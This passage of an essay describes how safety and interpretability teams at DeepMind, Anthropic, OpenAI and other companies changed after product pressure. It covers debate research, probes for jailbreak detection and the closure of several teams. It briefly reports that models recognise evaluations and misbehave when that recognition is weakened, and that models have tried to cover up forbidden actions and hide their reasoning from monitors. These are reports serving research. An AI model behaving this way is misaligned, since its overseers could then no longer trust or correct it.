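| Debate and other ways to supervise stronger AI | Central plan | Theory and early experiments | Active, with recent experiments unpublished |
| Causal theories of how agents behave | Active | Active | Active |
| Explaining "grokking" | Active | Dropped | Dropped |
| Interpretability | Active | Mostly sparse autoencoders | Mostly practical uses |
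| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Beginning | Major area | Shared with many Google teams |
| Monitoring and control of AI agents | Minor | Becoming a priority | Major area |
| Alignment of current Gemini models | Mostly avoided | Mostly avoided | New area |

Grokking is a neural network's sudden improvement on new examples long after it has learned its training examples almost perfectly. Shah and colleagues had hoped that explaining it would improve safety, and they stopped studying it when that hope went mostly unfulfilled.

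Research on debate is the best evidence that foundational alignment research can outlast a merger, because it has no obvious use in a current product. The researchers have made progress on one of debate's main weaknesses. A dishonest debater can break an easy problem into many hard pieces, so that its opponent knows there is an error but can't find it. In a newer version, the opponent gives a probability that each piece is true. The dishonest debater must then show which probability is unreasonable, but can't, because the pieces are too hard for it too. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that most of the effort in this area now goes into experiments with debate.

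Evidence about computing power comes only from the team's managers. Shah wrote in early 2025 that none of its projects was short of computing power. He estimated that a given percentage increase in staff would help about ten times as much as the same increase in computing power. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, still promised recruits "substantial amounts of compute". Both statements about computing power come from job advertisements, and neither specifies how much the team has. They are at least more encouraging than former employees' accounts of FAIR.

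The safety team's weakest result is its public output. By the Future of Life Institute's count, DeepMind published fewer safety papers in 2025 than in 2023, although the team had grown. Shah and Farquhar acknowledge that they have not published most of their work on safeguards. But they advised more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years, and a count of DeepMind's own papers would miss many of these. The public may therefore be learning as much from the team as before.

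By July 2026 the team had moved closer to products. Shah and Farquhar wrote that they now "focus more on landing things in production". In a new area, Deep Alignment, the team studies how training shapes Gemini's behaviour and works with the Gemini teams to put improvements into the model. The team had previously avoided such work because it took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks.

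Shah had defended that policy in 2024, when he described models as "still not that capable". He thought that most practical safety work had little to do with the problems his team studied, and that doing only that work would slow the team's research about tenfold. Two years later, he and Farquhar thought lessons from Gemini would probably carry over to the systems that might soon speed up AI research, because current models were similar enough to them. This change suits product leaders very well, but Shah had allowed for it in advance, which makes it less likely that one of them forced it on him.

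### The turn away from sparse autoencoders

DeepMind's interpretability researchers, led by Neel Nanda, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A language model's activity at a given layer is a list of thousands of numbers, which are hard to interpret one by one. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a sum of features from a very large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the model's activity, each d is a pattern the autoencoder has learned, and each f is that pattern's strength. Nearly all of the strengths are zero. Researchers hoped each feature would match one concept, so they could read off what the model was representing.

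In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a test of whether this helped with a practical task. They wanted to detect requests for harmful help, including requests disguised by a jailbreak, a form of words that tricks a model into complying. The standard detector is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the model's activity and raises an alarm if the total is high enough:

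score = w · x + b

They compared it with detectors that used only one or a few of the autoencoder's features. They expected detectors that used a few meaningful features to handle unfamiliar prompts better, because these would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind, including new jailbreaks and requests that only looked dangerous, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful text in capitals.

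| Detector | On familiar kinds of prompt | On unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One feature | Failed even on its training examples | Much worse than the probe |
| About 20 features | Good | Clearly worse than the probe |

Extra training on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when Smith and colleagues gave it the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity instead of the original, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded information the detector needed.

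Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone justified a change of direction, but other researchers had reported similarly disappointing results on other tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match autoencoders even on tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both.

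Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. In December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) set out a different approach for their team in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They would pick problems that matter for making AGI safe, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on tasks with a clear result.

The main example was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not misbehaved in any of the company's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When interpretability researchers altered the model's internal activity to weaken that recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They found the alteration by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

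### Scientific and commercial reasons

The team's reasons for giving up most of its work on sparse autoencoders seem to have been mainly scientific. It published results that were most embarrassing to itself, and outsiders could check them because the experiments used one of Google's open models. DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2, a new set of tools for outside researchers that includes sparse autoencoders. It probably would not have done so if it had only wanted to stop funding the subject.

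The team's decision to keep working on debate also supports this reading. Its early experiments with debate were disappointing too. On some tasks, a weak AI judge that read a debate was no more accurate than one that didn't. Shah and colleagues blamed the judges and continued because they thought training could improve them. If product leaders had been choosing topics by their value to Gemini, they should have cut debate before interpretability.

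But commercial needs may have influenced what counted as success. Around the time of the negative results, the team was already recruiting for a new applied interpretability group, whose job was to make models safer in production. Every company with a chatbot needs to detect harmful requests, and linear probes do this with little compute. The interpretability researchers later helped build probes into Gemini's defences against misuse. Sparse autoencoders might have done better on a different test, and Nanda and colleagues still consider them a powerful way to find unexpected things inside a model.

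*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay criticising the new approach, makes the related complaint that interpretability takes a lot of resources, and that if researchers judge it against less demanding methods that explain nothing, they will keep whatever wins the comparison and lose the work that produces understanding. Nanda and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that a task can measure understanding, for instance if researchers must discover a goal that their colleagues have secretly trained into a model. Their answer works when someone can design such a task, but it helps less with basic questions whose use nobody can yet see.

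Nanda and colleagues also have a reason to work on current models that is neither purely scientific nor commercial. They think AGI could arrive within two to five years, and they especially value work that would be useful by then. Anyone who believed this would want to work on current models, even at a charity. Many projects therefore serve both the team's safety concerns and Google's commercial interests, and outsiders will learn which matters more only when the two conflict.

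Shah told Wiblin that the team increasingly needed to recruit people who would "do the obvious thing and land it" and had less need of people who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to command of many languages. A change that improves safety can make Gemini worse on any of the others, so getting a known method into the model has become harder than thinking of one.

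### Teams that companies closed or moved

Teams that work on ethics and the social effects of AI have had a harder time than DeepMind's alignment team. Google's Ethical AI team lost both its leaders within three months. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and bias. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and did not meet the company's standard for publication. Google said it had accepted Gebru's resignation, while she said it had fired her. In February 2021 Google fired her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, and accused Mitchell of breaking its security rules by moving confidential files out of the company.

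Google kept the team under new management. The dispute was about publication review. It happened two years before ChatGPT gave Google a strong competitive reason to restrict papers, and no product group had just taken over the lab. A company may therefore resist criticism of a technology it plans to sell even when its researchers report to a scientist.

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. According to Platformer, the newsletter that broke the story, it had about 30 members in 2020 but only seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. A vice-president told the staff that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft replied that it had added responsible AI staff in its product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI,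 which it kept.

In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI product group. The company said they would continue to support responsible AI work across Meta. The move was not necessarily bad for users, since people close to a product can get its faults fixed. But it presumably made it harder for the members to study problems unrelated to Meta's next release.

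In 2026 Google moved about 90 responsibility staff from DeepMind to global affairs, which separated them from the researchers without putting them in a product group. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the staff would lose access, independence and the ability to detect threats. Google's reason for the move is unclear. Global affairs deals with governments, so staff who work on policy may gain influence there, but anyone who tests models needs to be close to the people who build them. It is misleading to call the group Google's AI safety team, as some coverage did, because DeepMind's responsibility teams were separate from Shah's.

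Meta's attempt to bring in safety staff from outside was even shorter. In June 2026 it hired people from Virtue AI, a security start-up that had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards institute. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta was letting them go little more than three months later. A Meta spokesperson blamed clashing work styles, said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned", and added that Meta Superintelligence Labs was still focused on safety and alignment. The explanation may be true, since many hirings of this kind fail. But Meta had little time to judge the newcomers' work, and a safety programme that changes its staff every few months can't complete long projects.

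These cases probably make safety teams look more fragile than they are, because journalists report when a team closes but rarely write about one that continues. But the teams are small, so a few departures can end work on a subject. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that everybody working on safety at such companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

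### Turner's resignation

Alex Turner left DeepMind's safety team in June 2026 over how Google sells its models, not over what it let him study. He had been there for more than two years and had helped invent activation steering, the kind of method Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5.

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner recalls first objecting to Google's sale of cloud services to parts of the US Department of Homeland Security, then trying to stop a military contract. In his essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he describes sending a proposal to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Nothing came of it before Google signed the deal in April, although senior managers had insisted it would not.

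The contract allows the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Turner said that Google had no veto over how the government used the models and had agreed to modify safety filters for it. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Google to reconsider. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that people regularly move between technology companies. That may be true, but it does not address Turner's objection.

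OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others accepted similar terms, so such deals were not limited to companies that had absorbed their labs. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Google's competitors were willing to supply the government, which made it harder for Google to refuse.

Turner's resignation is better evidence that safety researchers had little say over how Google used their work than that Google was withholding support from alignment research, since his former team still had its research topics. Researchers can spend months building a filter into Gemini, and a contract they had no power to stop can require Google to change it.

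### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year, even without a merger. The company founded it in July 2023 under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. It gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured so far. Both men left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would integrate the work more closely with the rest of its research. Leike, who moved to Anthropic, complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products" and said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

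A smaller OpenAI team lasted about 17 months. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI formed the team around September 2024 and confirmed in February 2026 that it had given the six or seven members other roles. The team's leader, Josh Achiam, became the company's chief futurist.

OpenAI continued to do safety research after losing these teams. The Future of Life Institute counted far more safety papers from the company in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. Some of the 2024 papers must have come from people on the Superalignment team before it closed, but other groups at OpenAI evidently did safety research too. The end of a named team is therefore an unreliable measure of how much research a company has given up.

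Anthropic's interpretability team stayed in the company but shifted its priorities. It had long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now focused more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months. The team still does some basic science on how models represent information and apply what they learn in one situation to others.

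Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what models have started to do. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs people who can find out why. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. If that continues, people who read a model's written reasoning will miss more of its mistakes, and Anthropic will have to examine the model's internal activity. The company already runs monitors that do this, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

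This closely resembles what happened at DeepMind, and Anthropic's change also took about a year. The similarity weakens the case for blaming DeepMind's change on Google. If anything, Anthropic wants results sooner, since Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind said in 2025 that they wanted their work to pay off within about ten years. The two statements are a year apart and cover slightly different work, so the difference may be smaller than it appears.

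But Anthropic sells AI models, and better monitors make those models easier to sell. The comparison makes it less likely that any commercial pressure came from a reorganisation, but it can't show whether such pressure affected both teams.

### Lost teams, changed topics and product work

| Team | What happened | Kind of change | Company's or team's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI (2020–21) | Both leaders left | Partial loss | A weak paper and a breach of security rules |
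| Microsoft, ethics and society (2023) | Closed | Loss | More staff on responsible AI elsewhere |
| Meta, Responsible AI (2023) | Most members joined the generative AI group | Move into product work | The work would continue across Meta |
| OpenAI, Superalignment (2024) | Closed after ten months | Loss | Closer integration with other research |
| DeepMind, AGI Safety and Alignment (2025–26) | Fewer autoencoders and more work on Gemini | New topics and partial move into product work | Disappointing results and more capable models |
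| OpenAI, Mission Alignment (2026) | Members got other roles | Loss | OpenAI confirmed the reassignments |
| Google, responsibility staff (2026) | Joined global affairs | Move into corporate affairs | Unclear |
| Meta, staff from Virtue AI (2026) | Dismissed | Loss | Clashing work styles |
| Anthropic, interpretability (2026) | Turned to results within 18 months | New topics | Misbehaving models and hidden reasoning |

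Two of the four safety teams that were lost completely were at OpenAI, which no larger company has absorbed, so absorption is a poor predictor of whether a safety team will survive. The companies' haste seems to have mattered more, at least at Microsoft in 2023. It may also have mattered more whether the team's advice was likely to delay a product or make it look bad.

A change of topic does harm only if the abandoned questions were still worth studying. DeepMind's researchers said their work on grokking had run its course, so there was little reason to continue it. The harm from abandoning complete reverse-engineering of a neural network is harder to judge, because both companies found the task difficult but neither showed that it was impossible. If the two largest groups of specialists turn to more immediate goals at about the same time, universities may be left to pursue it with fewer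 people and smaller models.

The move into product-facing safety work is harder to spot because the team and its members stay the same. One test is whether a project would still be worth doing if the company cancelled its next model. Research on debate would be, but a detector tuned to one version of Gemini would not. Much of Deep Alignment's work falls in between, since its researchers try to choose methods that will also work on future systems and then build them into the current one. Farquhar and Shah expect this implementation work to take up a growing share of their effort, but they also plan to keep working on ways to align much more powerful AI.

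### What protects a team

A safety team's strongest protection is probably being useful to releases, because managers would quickly notice if the people doing that work were gone. DeepMind's alignment team was responsible for much of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding what to do about them. Many teams across Google now work on the framework. Shah and Farquhar think it kept the company aware of severe risks and gave it time to prepare safeguards such as probes, which affect many parts of its software.

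However, that protects only the commercially useful part of the agenda. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (*Safeguarding the safeguards*, 2023) point out that alignment work has commercial value as well as safety value. They advise governments and others acting in the public interest to support work that specifically reduces accidents or misuse. In DeepMind's case, this would be an argument for outside funders to support research on debate before research on probes.

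Microsoft also cut its ethics and society team, although the team's purpose was to help people design products. Good advice can be unwelcome when it delays a launch. Shah told Wiblin that outsiders should treat AI companies as apathetic instead of hostile, because they do care about safety but can make only a few changes at a time. By that reasoning, a team is least likely to be cut when its proposals disrupt the product very little, which is a worrying incentive for people who may one day have to stop a release.

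A senior sponsor can protect work that has no immediate use. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, was the alignment team's executive sponsor in 2024, and Farquhar and Shah still reported strong support from the leadership in July 2026. That was a few weeks before Hassabis stopped running the lab day to day, so it is weak evidence of support under his successor. Sutskever was about as senior a sponsor as a team could have, but Superalignment ended when he left. Hassabis was still in charge of DeepMind when Turner sent him a proposal, but the Pentagon deal went ahead. A sponsor can more easily defend a research budget than overrule the parent company on a large contract.

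Public promises are useful mainly when outsiders can check them. OpenAI promised Superalignment a fixed share of its computing power, but nobody outside could see whether the team received it. Anthropic publishes safety goals with target dates and records when it completes or changes them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal, set in February 2026, for the company to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. The deadline was January 2027, and Anthropic reported success in October 2026. The goal gave managers a reason to keep the people working on it, but Anthropic set it and was free to change it. The goal also concerned a product's defences, and it is much easier to set a deadline for those than for a theory of how to supervise superhuman AI.

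Shah opposes firm commitments because research changes too fast. A few years ago, many researchers wanted to train models on more writing about alignment so that the models could help with the subject. Now many would remove that writing from the training data, because a model might learn from it to imitate malicious AI or evade safeguards. A company that had committed to the old plan would be making its models less safe. This is a good argument against promising a particular method, but it doesn't apply to a promise of staff or computing power, which researchers could use for whatever they currently think best.

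In February 2025, Google also revised its principles to remove a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Some DeepMind staff in London responded to this and to the Pentagon deal by trying to form a union. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. A recognised union could negotiate with Google in a way that a single researcher can't, though its members have campaigned mainly about military contracts and might not prioritise research budgets.

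Regulation is harder for a company to withdraw from. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so a company that sells in Europe needs people who can do this. Shah has pointed out that Google published its Frontier Safety Framework before it and other companies made safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. But Google published the framework only a few days before the summit, when it presumably knew the commitments were planned.

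Rules like these mostly protect evaluations, and a company can comply without funding any foundational research. Regulators could change that by asking for evidence that current methods can't supply. Shah expects DeepMind to argue in the medium term that Gemini is safe because the company could catch and contain its misbehaviour, even if its goals are wrong. A regulator that accepted only this kind of argument would give companies a reason to pay for research on control. If it also asked how people would judge the work of an AI more capable than themselves, a product leader would have a reason to pay for research on debate.
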